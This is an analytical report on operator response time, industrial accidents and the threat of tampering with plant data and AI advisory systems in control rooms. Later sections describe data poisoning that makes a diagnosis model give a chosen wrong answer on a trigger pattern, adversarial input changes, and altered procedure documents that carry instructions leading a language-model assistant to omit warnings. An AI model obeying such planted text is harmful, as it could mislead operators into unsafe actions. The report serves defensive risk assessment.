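The time window runs from the start of the event until the action would no longer help. In the reactor example, it ends when the temperature reaches the limit at which the safety system trips. The crew cannot use all of it, because some time passes before a cue appears and someone acknowledges it. What remains is the time available:

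$$T_{\text{avail}} = T_{\text{window}} - T_{\text{delay}}$$

The delay is longer when an alarm sounds only after a reading has crossed its limit or when a controller compensates for a clogging strainer.

The time required is the sum of everything that has to happen after the cue:

$$T_{\text{req}} = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{respond}}$$

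The last term, which is easy to forget, is the time the plant takes to respond. A crew that must cool a reactor below a certain temperature succeeds only once the temperature falls below that limit, which happens some time after the crew opens the valve. The NRC notes that the cooling typically takes much longer than starting it, and the crew cannot speed it up.

Both times vary, because crews work at different speeds and no two transients are identical. The probability that the crew runs out of time is

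$$P_t = P(T_{\text{req}} > T_{\text{avail}}) = \int_0^\infty \left[1 - F_{\text{req}}(t)\right] f_{\text{avail}}(t)\, dt$$

The term in brackets is the share of crews that would still be working at time $t$, and $f_{\text{avail}}(t)$ is how likely the available time is to end then.

The NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Under this distribution, most crews finish near the median and a few take much longer, as researchers have observed in control rooms.

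Suppose the reactor crew has exactly 15 minutes from the alarm until the safety system trips. A typical crew might take one minute to notice the alarm, three to diagnose lost cooling, one to decide to cut the feed and one to do it, and the temperature might take two more to turn. That gives a median of 8 minutes. With a log standard deviation of 0.4, about two-thirds of crews would take between 5.4 and 11.9 minutes. The chance of running out of time is

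$$P_t = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(15/8)}{0.4}\right) = 1 - \Phi(1.57) \approx 0.06$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. About 6% of crews would fail.

Suppose the advisory system wrongly identifies the sensor as the cause, and the crew spends five minutes on that idea before dropping it. The median rises to 13 minutes and the chance of failure to about 36%. The delay uses a third of the 15 minutes but makes failure six times as likely, because a typical crew now finishes only two minutes before the limit.

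The result depends on two assumptions. The first is a log standard deviation of 0.4, which is larger than the NRC's suggested 0.28, a value based on recorded times for actions inside nuclear control rooms. The second is that the log standard deviation stays the same when the median rises to 13 minutes, which implies that slow crews lose more than five minutes. The table shows the chance of running out of time under each assumption.

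| Log standard deviation | No false lead | Every crew loses exactly 5 minutes | Median rises to 13 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1% | 21% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 29% | 36% |

The false lead matters more than either assumption. With a median of 13 minutes, the crew would need about 24 minutes instead of 15 to bring the risk back to 6%.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how accurate an adviser has to be. If right advice shortens the diagnosis by two minutes, the median falls to 6 minutes and the chance of running out of time drops from 6% to about 1%. Wrong advice raises that chance to 36%. If the crew follows all the advice, the adviser reduces the overall risk only if it is right more than about 87% of the time in transients like this one. This threshold is a low estimate, because it assumes that every crew recovers from wrong advice after five minutes. A supplier's accuracy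 figure from normal operation would not show whether an adviser meets the threshold.

Time is only part of the NRC's estimate. The other part, $P_c$, is the probability that the crew makes a mistake even with enough time, for example by misreading a display or choosing the wrong procedure. The overall probability of failure is

$$P = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t)$$

If $P_c$ is 5%, the total is about 11% without the false lead and 39% with it. The NRC counts the effect of time pressure on judgement in $P_c$, and defines $P_t$ for crews working at a normal pace without complications. Including the delay from a false lead in the time required therefore goes beyond that definition. This seems reasonable for a crew that drops the wrong diagnosis late, but the failure of a crew that never drops it belongs in $P_c$. An assessor should not count the same mistake in both.

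Assessors can estimate how long crews at a real plant need by timing them in a simulator and asking operators how long the fastest and slowest crews would take. In one of the NRC's examples, half the crews finish within 30 minutes and 95% within 40, which is enough to determine the lognormal curve. Times recorded while every display is correct don't include time spent on false leads, so assessors also need simulator runs with wrong advice.

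Using a single figure for the time available understates the risk. If the 15 minutes in the example were a median, with a log standard deviation of 0.2, the risk without a false lead would be 8% instead of 6%. A single figure for the time required can also hide differences among crews and plant conditions, according to *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability from the Convolution* (2024).

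### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened to release it and the reactor shut itself down, as designed. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

A light on the control panel showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

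Two minutes into the transient, emergency pumps started automatically and pushed about 3,800 litres of water a minute into the system. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The level was rising, and they had learned in training never to let the system fill completely. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, they shut one down and cut the flow to less than a tenth of that rate.

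The water in the reactor then began to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, raising the water level there further. The operators saw this as more evidence of too much water and began to drain some. As the reactor lost water, the level reading kept rising, which seemed to justify draining more.

Several cues contradicted this picture. After the emergency pumps came on, pressure kept falling while the temperature of the cooling water stayed constant, and the Kemeny Commission concluded that this combination should have alerted the crew to a leak. The recorded temperature of the pipe below the relief valve also reached 285°F (141°C), above the 200°F (93°C) that one procedure gave as the sign of an open valve. But the pipe normally ran at nearly 200°F because of a slight leak, and the shift supervisor thought it was still cooling down after the valve had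 opened briefly. At 4:11 an alarm signalled that water was collecting at the bottom of the containment building.

Eight minutes into the transient, someone discovered that two valves on the emergency supply to the steam generators were closed. A maintenance tag had covered the indicator light for one of them. The commission found that the closed valves had no significant effect on the outcome but added to the crew's confusion.

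The operators closed a backup valve and stopped the leak at 6:22, after 2 hours and 22 minutes. By 6:15 the water had fallen below the top of the reactor core, and the core suffered severe damage. Just before the backup valve closed, a representative of the reactor's supplier asked by telephone whether it was shut. Witnesses disagreed about whether his question prompted the crew to act.

On these figures, the crew had enough time. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same supplier, and operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. If the median response time were 20 minutes and the crew had two hours, the formula would give a few chances in a million of running out of time, even with a log standard deviation of 0.4. Nearly all the risk lay in $P_c$, the probability that the crew would misunderstand the plant.

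The accident also shows that the time available depends on the crew's actions as well as the plant. The commission found that the core would have escaped damage if the crew had left the emergency pumps alone, so the crew's early mistake created the deadline. Methods such as the NRC's, which Chen and colleagues criticise for treating human actions as static events, handle this kind of case badly. A time budget for an advisory system should account for advice that shortens the time left.

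"Loss of situation awareness" accurately describes the crew's state, since they saw most of the relevant readings but misunderstood them. Design, training and procedures better explain why they misunderstood. The operators at Davis-Besse had also cut back the emergency water, apparently because the pressurizer level was rising. When crews at two plants make the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be something they share. One of the supplier's engineers had warned in an internal memo that a repeat at full power could damage the fuel, but nobody told other plants what operators should do.

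The Kemeny Commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident. It also found that faults in training, procedures and control room design had made such an accident eventually inevitable. It recommended instruments that show the actual position of valves.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after a month's shutdown. They were filling a distillation tower with flammable liquid and heating it. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the level shown on the control room display with the actual level in the tower.

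| Time | Reading, % of instrument's range | Displayed level | Real level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93 | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88 | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80 | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78 | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The instrument covered only the bottom few metres of the tower. Once the liquid had submerged it, the reading depended on the liquid's density. Heating made the liquid less dense, so the displayed level fell slowly while the tower filled. Before noon the liquid stood at fifteen times its normal height, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE).

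The board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, saw a safe and slightly falling level on the display. When pressure rose in the tower, the crew vented the tower. At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and the relief valves opened. The operator noticed that a high-level alarm on the drum receiving the discharge had not sounded, and concluded that leftover gas was causing the pressure. That alarm had also failed, and investigators found that its float was corroded and had a hole in it.

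The best cue was the difference between what went into the unit and what came out. Feed had been entering since 9:51, but the heavy product did not begin to leave until 12:59. The screen the operator was watching showed the product leaving the unit but not the liquid entering it. A second high-level alarm on the tower should have sounded during the night at 2.4 metres but never did. Dirt inside the tower's glass gauge kept anyone from checking the level by eye.

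The crew had nearly three and a half hours from 9:51 until the tower overflowed. They recognised no warning in that period, so the delay before the cue used up almost all the available time. About six minutes remained once the relief valves had opened. An operator shut off the furnace fuel five seconds before the vapour ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

Situation awareness explains little here. A freeze-probe test would have shown that the operator knew the displayed level but was badly wrong about the state of the tower. An alert operator might still have asked where three hours of feed had gone, and not asking was a failure of comprehension, but the screen made the question easy to miss.

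The decisions before the restart explain more. Operators had reported that the level instrument was inaccurate, but supervisors postponed the repair until after the start-up. A supervisor stopped technicians who were checking the critical alarms because there was no time, then initialled the procedure as though they had finished. BP's guidelines recommended extra experienced staff for start-ups. Amoco, which owned the refinery before merging with BP, had found that incidents were ten times as likely during a start-up as in normal operation. The only supervisor experienced with the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and nobody with technical training replaced him. The board operator was also responsible for two other units.

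BP's own investigation had a different emphasis, and the company maintained that its personnel's failure to follow established procedures was one of the critical factors, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The crew did depart from procedure, but so did the supervisors who let the unit start with instruments they knew were faulty. The Chemical Safety Board blamed the whole company in its release *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. The Board's finding is more useful to an assessor, because a better-trained operator would still have faced the same display.

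### Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The captain had left the cockpit, leaving two copilots at the controls.

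The pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. Throughout this, the pilots had a flight director, an advisory system that draws bars on the main display to show how far to raise or lower the nose. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, moved the aircraft's controls itself.

France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that the flight director had probably been advising the pilot to raise the nose. *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (AIN, 2012) reports that the pilot apparently followed this advice, which would be a fatal commission error. The evidence is indirect because the flight recorder did not store the flight director's commands and investigators had to reconstruct them. The reconstruction cannot establish whether the pilot was looking at the flight director bars.

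According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew recognised that they had lost reliable airspeed readings but did not carry out the checklist for that failure. They then either dismissed the stall warnings as false or took the aircraft's shaking as a sign that they were flying too fast.

Strong cues contradicted these conclusions. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that an A330 shakes in this way only as it approaches a stall. Neither pilot mentioned the warning.

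The BEA divides the last part of the flight at the autopilot's disconnection and the start of the stall warning about 45 seconds later. The aircraft hit the water a little over four minutes after the disconnection. The crew could use only part of that time, because a stalled aircraft needs height to recover.

Time was therefore much tighter than in the other two accidents. The pilots had about 45 seconds to notice the false speeds, disregard the flight director, and lower the nose to prevent the stall. Even a small delay caused by bad advice could have used up all of that time. Once the stall had begun, they had to lower the nose and then wait for the aircraft to regain speed.

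The stall warning also gave misleading feedback. The magazine Aviation Safety reports that the warning did not sound when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The speed was that low for much of the descent. The warning could therefore stop while a pilot kept the nose high, then sound again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and gained speed. A crew that already doubted the warning had good reason to misinterpret these changes.

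Loss of situation awareness explains more here than in the other accidents, because the crew did not act on a true and prominent warning. They also had a checklist for the failure they had recognised. But loss of situation awareness does not explain why two professional pilots ignored a warning for 54 seconds. The display did not directly show the angle at which the wings met the air, and the flight director may have been giving commands that conflicted with the alarm. The probes also had a known weakness, and Air France had begun replacing them two days before the crash.

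The BEA recommended that regulators review the conditions under which the stall warning works and ensure the crew is told whenever the flight director disengages or comes back on. Agarwal reports that the BEA also wanted Airbus to review the flight director so that in a stall it would either switch off permanently or show appropriate orders. An assessor can likewise ask the supplier of any advisory system what appears on the screen when the readings behind the advice have failed.

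## Tracing how an attack on advice could become a safety event

Ice blocked the airspeed probes on Air France 447 and caused false readings. Someone who tampers with a plant's data can cause the same kind of false reading deliberately, and any advisory system that uses the data may then give bad advice. Several other things must also go wrong before anyone is hurt, and each is a chance to stop the attack.

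The two real attacks described below, Stuxnet and Triton, hit conventional control and safety equipment. The evidence about tampering with learned models comes from computer tests that involved no operators or plants.

### Five links between tampering and harm

Suppose that at the reactor with the clogged strainer, someone has altered the data that the advisory system receives, so that it wrongly blames the temperature sensor. Five things must then happen for the attack to cause harm:

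1. The tampering changes the advice.
2. The operators accept the advice.
3. Their action, or their decision not to act, takes effect in the plant.
4. The plant leaves its safe range.
5. The safety system does not stop it.

Breaking any one of these links prevents the harm. The advisory system may reject the altered data. The crew may notice the warm jacket water and reject the diagnosis. If they accept it and hold the feed steady, a control system rule could still override them and cut the feed when the cooling valve has been fully open for several minutes. Someone may clear the strainer before the temperature reaches the limit. Finally, the safety system may cut the feed at the limit, in which case nobody is hurt but the plant loses production, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to stop production.

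The probability of harm is the product of five probabilities,

$$P(\text{harm}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a link holds if all the earlier ones have held. If any of them is zero, so is the product.

Youngblood and Le Blanc (2018), in *Adapting Traditional Logic Modeling Techniques to Address Cyberattack*, apply the same logic with fault trees, which engineers use to find the combinations of events that cause a failure. Their example is a nitric acid cooler whose controller adjusts the cooling water. They found six combinations that would send overheated acid onward and hide this from the operators. Each combines one cause, such as a false low temperature sent to the controller, with one to three false indications, and every element is necessary.

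Because no protection is perfect, the aim is to protect at least two events in every combination. In a larger example with 96 combinations of three events each, protecting a chosen set of 14 events achieves this. An event counts as protected only if every route to it is closed. If an insider can alter a signal at the equipment and an outsider can alter it over the network, the plant has to block both.

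The method assumes that operators will realise something is wrong if any indication still contradicts the others. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Texas City suggest this is optimistic, because both crews missed or misread evidence that contradicted their picture of the plant.

### Where tampering can enter

*Cyber security in the nuclear industry* (Ayodeji, Mohamed and colleagues, 2023), a review of nuclear control systems, describes five routes for an attack: the network, the controllers, the signals to and from sensors and equipment, the people, and the supply chain. A machine-learning adviser gives an attacker more to alter, because its advice also depends on its training data and sometimes on documents it reads.

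| What someone alters | What the operator sees | A check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data, before any system uses it | The display, alarms and advice agree and are all wrong. | A gauge on the equipment, or a calculation such as flow in minus flow out |
| The display only | The readings are false, but the advice may still be right. | Asking why the advice and the display disagree |
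| The adviser's training data | The adviser works well until a particular condition occurs, then gives a wrong diagnosis beside true readings. | Comparing the diagnosis with the readings, and testing on cases from an independent source |
| The data sent to the adviser | The readings are true, but the diagnosis or forecast is wrong. | Comparing the adviser's input with the control system's own record |
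| Documents that a language-model assistant reads | The answer is fluent and correctly cites an altered document. | Comparing the document with a protected master copy |

In the last three rows, the operator's display is still accurate, so a crew that checks the advice against the readings can reject it. In the first row, that check fails, as it does when a shared sensor sticks.

A false display can lead a crew to disturb a healthy plant even without an adviser. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a method for securing the operator's situation awareness*, demonstrated this on a simulated reactor connected to real control hardware. They falsified the displayed water level in the pressurizer, the tank whose level also misled the crew at Three Mile Island. When the displayed level changed abruptly, the operators recognised that the data were bad. When it drifted slowly downward,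 they followed their procedure and added water, so the real level rose without any tampering with the valve.

The researchers then added software that estimates the level from the valve flows and a process model, and gives less weight to readings that keep disagreeing with its estimate. A revised procedure told operators to check the safety readings when the gap passed half a metre. With this help, the operators recognised that the real level was rising and avoided the sharp rise.

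The demonstration covers one control function, and Lee and colleagues do not report how many operators took part, so it is better evidence for the software than for how crews behave. They also warn that the estimate may become unreliable if the valve and pump data are false or if more than half of the other readings are false.

Tampering with a learned model's input can be harder to see. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned models that predict pressure and flow throughout a simulated heat exchanger from 102 input values. On ordinary test data, all four had errors of 1.3% to 1.5%. The researchers then ran a computer search for changes to a few inputs that would spoil the prediction while staying within physical limits. The table shows how often the search raised the error to 30%.

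| Model | 1 value altered | 3 values altered | 10 values altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |

The models are about equally accurate in normal use but differ greatly under attack, so a supplier's accuracy figure doesn't show how vulnerable a model is. Adding random noise to the inputs wouldn't reveal the weakness either, because random changes of the same size as the attacks almost never worked. Every successful change to a single value also passed a standard outlier check.

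Roy and colleagues overstate one result. Their abstract reports errors of 37% to 63% from altering fewer than 1% of the inputs, which would be one value out of 102. In their results, no change to a single value produced an error of 40%, so the larger errors must have needed more changes. They also assume that someone has already corrupted the data, and they did not test operators. The study therefore provides evidence about only the first of the five links.

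Tampering with training data is hard to detect before the adviser goes into service. An attacker can add records that teach the model to give a chosen wrong diagnosis whenever a particular pattern appears. Chae and colleagues point out that such a model stays highly accurate on clean data, so it would pass an ordinary acceptance test.

There seems to be little public evidence on attacks that alter the documents an assistant uses. If someone changes the temperature limit in a pump procedure, a language-model assistant may quote the wrong limit and cite the procedure correctly. An operator who opens the citation will find the same wrong number. An altered document could also contain text that the model treats as an instruction, for example to leave out a warning. An operator who had never seen the warning would have no reason to notice that it was missing. Research on using these assistants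 during transients is at an early stage. The programme of the Korean Nuclear Society's *AI-Accelerated Nuclear R&D* workshop in May 2026 lists a talk from KAERI on the subject, based on simulation data.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges separate uranium gas. Public accounts often merge its two versions, but *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) distinguishes them.

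The earlier version of Stuxnet infected the controllers of the system that protects the centrifuges from excess gas pressure. When a specific combination of process conditions occurred, the malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor values. It then closed valves to raise the pressure while replaying the recording in a loop. The recording went to the operators' screens and to any alarm software, so both indicated normal operation. The legitimate control program kept running on the false values, but its commands had no effect.

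Stuxnet moved the valves itself, so the attack required only that the operators leave the plant alone. The recording of normal readings gave them no reason to intervene. An advisory system connected to the same controllers would have received the same recording and probably reported that the plant was operating normally.

This was a common-cause failure, because one attack defeated the display, the alarms and the protection together. A pressure gauge with no connection to the controllers could have exposed it. The loop was another clue, since real readings fluctuate and do not repeat exactly every 21 seconds. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) describes software designed to find replayed signals in reactor data.

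The later version, introduced in 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges. It raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes and, about a month later, slowed the centrifuges almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Langner says nearly every publication wrongly attributes the replayed recording to this version. This version instead suspended the normal control program, so a screen that took its values from the controller would have kept showing the last normal speed. The protection system still worked. Staff might also have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down together, a sound malicious software cannot falsify, if they had taken off their ear protection.

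The extent of the damage is uncertain. Langner notes that nobody has published how many controllers were infected, and that the problems inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. Stuxnet therefore proves that attackers can build software that makes a plant look normal to its operators during an attack, but it provides little evidence of how quickly a crew would notice the deception.

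### Triton

In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to target Schneider Electric safety controllers at a refinery in the Middle East. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, the attacker gained remote access to the engineering workstation for the controllers and tried to reprogram them. Some of the controllers went into a safe state and stopped the plant. The US Justice Department, which later charged an employee of a Russian state research institute, says the malware caused a fault that led to two automatic emergency shutdowns.

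A press account circulated by InfoSec News says that the first shutdown, in June, was mistakenly blamed on a mechanical glitch, and that the owners called in investigators only after a second shutdown in August.

The safe outcome is weak evidence that safety systems can resist attack, because better-written malware might have stayed hidden. In Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*, Andrew Kling, who was in charge of cyber security at the company, says that a mistake in the malware accidentally tripped the controllers. Automation World says that the safety system responded appropriately. Both can be true, because the controllers are designed to stop the plant when they detect an internal fault, and the mistake caused one.

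Nobody found software intended to cause the physical damage itself. According to Security Affairs, the security company Mandiant, which investigated, had "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing that capability and had shut the plant down by accident.

Triton attacked only the last of the five links. A refinery with a disabled safety system can run normally for months with no unusual sign in the control room. The danger comes when something else goes wrong, possibly an ordinary fault. If the safety system were disabled at the reactor with the clogged strainer, a wrong diagnosis could lead to a runaway reaction instead of a shutdown.

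Operators therefore need to know whether the safety system is intact. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended that operator stations display an alarm whenever the key switch on this type of safety controller is in the programming position, and that the plant remove and secure the key. It also advised that laptops used on other networks never connect to the safety network without proper cleaning. The attack was narrowly aimed, and Dragos judged in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that it probably posed no immediate threat to other customers. But in 2022 the FBI warned that the Russian institute behind the attack was still targeting the energy sector.

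### Attacks on AI advisers

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public report of an attack on an AI adviser in an operating plant, but this is only slightly reassuring. Lee and colleagues list seven cyber security incidents at nuclear facilities between 2003 and 2019, including some that were not attacks, such as a network overload and a shutdown after a software upgrade. None involved an AI adviser, but very few facilities could have had an AI adviser then. Plants may also not publicise an attack, or may not recognise one, as the first Triton shutdown shows.

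Chae and colleagues provide the most direct assessment of the risk to a control room adviser in their study of the diagnosis module of KAERI's operator support system. They argue that the system could endanger the plant by showing a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, which might confuse operators and lead them into error. Because large changes to the data could make operators suspicious, they concentrate on small ones.

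Both parts of the argument are plausible. Operators in Lee and colleagues' experiment noticed an abrupt change in the pressurizer level but not a slow drift, and 43% of participants in the life-support experiment followed a wrong diagnosis from an aid that had been right 18 times. However, neither experiment involved an attack on a learned adviser or tested whether people accept a wrong diagnosis more often when its stated confidence is higher.

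The paper's data cover much less than its argument. The researchers scored how much each reading contributed to the model's diagnosis at each moment of three simulated accidents: a loss of coolant, a steam generator tube rupture and an excessive demand for steam. In the third, the scores had one prominent peak, which the researchers interpret as a point where interference could have a large effect.

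They conclude that the study highlighted "the feasibility of inducing misdiagnosis", but they report no altered inputs, resulting misdiagnoses or success rates. They describe the attacks and countermeasures as future work. The pilot shows which readings the model uses, which is a good reason to protect those readings first, but it doesn't show that a small change to any of them would reverse the diagnosis. Roy and colleagues found that the model with the most narrowly concentrated sensitivity was not the easiest to push into large errors, so a peak in the scores is an unreliable guide to a model's vulnerability.

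Chae and colleagues also exclude attackers who know the model's internal details, because they consider such knowledge highly unlikely in nuclear software. That assumption seems too optimistic. Lee and colleagues list malicious insiders as a possible entry point, and Langner argues that whoever designed Stuxnet's pressure attack had deep knowledge of the plant.

KAERI's other publications do not fill the gap. *Assessing Vulnerability of Nuclear AI using Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Chae and Koo, 2023) had already proposed finding the most influential readings, disturbing them and measuring how the model's confidence changes, but the experiments were still under way and there was no criterion for how much confidence is enough. The word "adversarial" in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Nuclear Power Plant Fault Diagnosis Using Adversarial Debiasing* (Shin, Kim and Koo, 2026) refers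 to a training method that discourages the model from relying on misleading patterns, not to attacks.

*Extended Testing Strategies for Enhancing Reliability of an Intelligent Decision Support System* (Jang and Koo, 2026) comes closest to a defence. It sets out how to test a prototype that advises operators and takes no control actions. If its confidence falls below a set level, the system has to block the advice and sound an alarm. The tests also have to confirm that the model in the control room is identical to the approved one, and that the system rejects attempts to insert another. The paper presents a test plan and reports no results from any attack.

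Neither measure fully addresses the danger that Chae and colleagues describe. A confidence threshold blocks only low-confidence diagnoses, so a wrong diagnosis with high confidence passes. Comparing the model with the approved version reveals a later substitution, but if someone corrupted the training data before approval, the approved version would already be corrupted. Jang and Koo plan to have experts check the training labels against their own knowledge. That could catch crude tampering, but probably not a few carefully chosen altered records among many thousands.

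### How an attack differs from a random fault

A random fault can also make the advice wrong, and the same five links then connect the fault to an accident. Unlike a random fault, an attacker can affect several of the probabilities at once.

Suppose that the adviser is wrong by chance in 1% of transients, that crews accept wrong advice 40% of the time, and that their decision stands 90% of the time. Suppose also that the plant then leaves its safe range half the time, and that the safety system fails once in 1,000 demands. These figures are invented, but they show the relative sizes of these probabilities.

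| Probability that each link holds | Random fault | Attack timed for a transient | Timed attack that also disables the safety system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice is wrong | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| The crew accepts it | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Nothing overrides the decision | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The plant leaves its safe range | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The safety system fails | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| **Harm** | **about 2 in a million** | **about 2 in 10,000** | **18 in 100** |

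In this example, timing the attack multiplies the risk by 100, and also disabling the safety system multiplies it by another 1,000. The first column gives the risk per transient and the others give the risk per successful tampering, so the table does not show how often harm would occur. We can't estimate that frequency from past failure rates, because they don't predict whether someone will attack.

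If a more alert crew accepted wrong advice half as often, the risk would halve in every column, but the reduction would be large only in the last, at nine cases in every 100. Keeping the safety system out of the attacker's reach would reduce the risk far more.

Stuxnet's earlier version did both things in the last column, waiting for particular process conditions and blocking the protection. But attacking several layers is difficult. Langner considers the pressure attack so over-engineered that almost any change to the plant's configuration would have defeated it, and Iran did later change the number of centrifuges in each group. Lee and colleagues assume that no attacker can fully know a reactor's physics or falsify all the safety readings at once, so false readings would disagree somewhere with true ones. This is reasonable for most attackers, but a plant that a government might target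 should not depend on it.

Crews also have to respond differently to an attack than to a fault. Replacing a faulty sensor fixes the problem, but if someone is altering the signal, the new sensor's readings will be just as false. Lee and colleagues expect crews to replace the sensor anyway, because crews rarely consider the possibility of an attack. If a replacement sensor shows the same strange reading, the crew should suspect the path between the sensor and the screen, and treat advice that depends on that reading as unreliable until someone has checked the path.

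## Testing whether control room crews notice falsified information

A crew must notice that a reading is wrong before it can suspect tampering. A few small simulator studies have tested whether operators notice false readings and, if they do, whether they suspect an attack. All of these studies used conventional displays without an advisory system, so they show how operators treat false readings but not how they treat advice that software derives from those readings.

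### Two operators and two coolant leaks

Sandia National Laboratories and Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which both work for the US Department of Energy, ran the pilot that comes closest to a real control room. Sandia's *Enhancing Power Plant Safety through Coupling Plant Simulators to Cyber Digital Architecture* (2018) defines the pilot's two questions as whether operators can recognise that their indicators are wrong and whether they still keep the plant safe.

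*Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes two operators who worked as one crew for three days in a full-scale simulated control room at INL. The supervisor chose the procedures and called out the steps, and the other operator checked the plant and worked the controls. They had 60 years of combined experience, according to a talk by Adams (2019) with the same title.

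The crew faced two accidents in which a reactor loses cooling water. In one, two normally closed valves opened over 20 seconds and locked open, sending water at full reactor pressure into a cooling system not rated for it. In the other, a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. Each accident occurred three times, once with true displays and twice with false ones that showed normal values. The researchers mixed in other malfunctions so the crew would not learn to expect these two.

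Adams and colleagues predicted that false displays would make the plant less safe, increase the workload and lower the operators' ratings of their own performance. The results supported none of these predictions. The reactor core had enough cooling in every run, and neither the workload ratings nor the performance ratings differed significantly. In the accident with the two valves, the operators reported a higher workload and poorer performance when the displays were true. Adams and colleagues attributed this to the order of the runs, because the operators were still struggling to find the right panels when they saw the true displays.

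The operators noticed some of the false readings. In interviews before they knew the purpose of the study, they said something had been wrong with the indicators in a few runs, and joked about one that "it could be a cyber-attack". Eye tracking showed that they looked near the false displays, but not how they interpreted what they saw.

### Why the pilot is a weak test

The researchers ran the true displays first, on the opening day, so that the operators would not yet have any reason to doubt them. The operators later said that they had tried to diagnose each problem that day, then switched to simply following the procedures, as they would at work. By the time they saw the false displays, they also knew the room, which had been unfamiliar on the first day. If the false displays made the work harder, practice and the simpler strategy could have hidden the effect.

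There were also only four runs with false displays, all by one crew. If such displays caused crews to fail half the time, four successes in four runs would still happen about once in 16 tries. Four runs by the same two people also provide less evidence than four runs by different crews.

Whether the core stayed cooled is an imprecise measure of what the crew understood. According to Adams, the simulator logs show that automatic protection acted before the operators in some runs. The protection apparently still received true signals, so the core might have stayed cooled even if the crew had been completely deceived. A less famous fault would also have been a harder test, because nuclear operators know the stuck relief valve accident well, and the crew said that one of the runs reminded them of Three Mile Island.

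Other flaws made the test harder than real work. A crew typically has five people, but this one had two and nobody to send into the plant to look at a gauge. The alarm sounds did not come from the panel that needed attention, and the researchers had to find some of the procedures during a run.

### Following procedures before diagnosing

The most useful finding is that the operators said they follow the procedures until the plant is stable, and that only then does anyone work out what went wrong. *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory* (Hall, Joe and colleagues, 2023), a review of research at INL's simulator, traces a related change in training to the accident at Three Mile Island, after which crews were taught to protect the reactor's cooling first, whatever alarms go off.

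The habit of following procedures gives crews some protection against false displays. A crew that restores cooling because the procedure calls for it does not need to know which valve is leaking or why one display disagrees with the others. Before the pilot, Sandia National Laboratories expected existing procedures to be "likely inadequate for targeted cyber-attacks". The pilot does not support that expectation, at least for an attack that only makes some displays look normal.

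The protection is weaker when the false reading determines which procedure the crew follows, as with the falsified pressurizer level described earlier, which misled operators this way. Hall and colleagues note that the Sandia pilot assumed an unsophisticated attacker who knew little about the plant or its procedures. Operators rely heavily on procedures and learn to trust them, so an attacker who knows the procedures could use them to make the crew cause the damage. INL has studied this kind of attack and has separately explored a support system to help operators identify attacks, but the review gives no crew results for either. Sandia planned a follow-up that would try to mislead operators into choosing the wrong procedure.

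The same weakness would affect the reactor with the clogged strainer. Suppose the plant's procedure for a drifted temperature sensor is to hold the feed steady and call a technician. A crew that follows this procedure because of a false reading will do what the mistaken adviser recommended, and will feel safer doing it.

### Fault or attack?

Noticing that a reading is false is different from suspecting that someone falsified it. Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, which runs the Halden simulator, has studied both.

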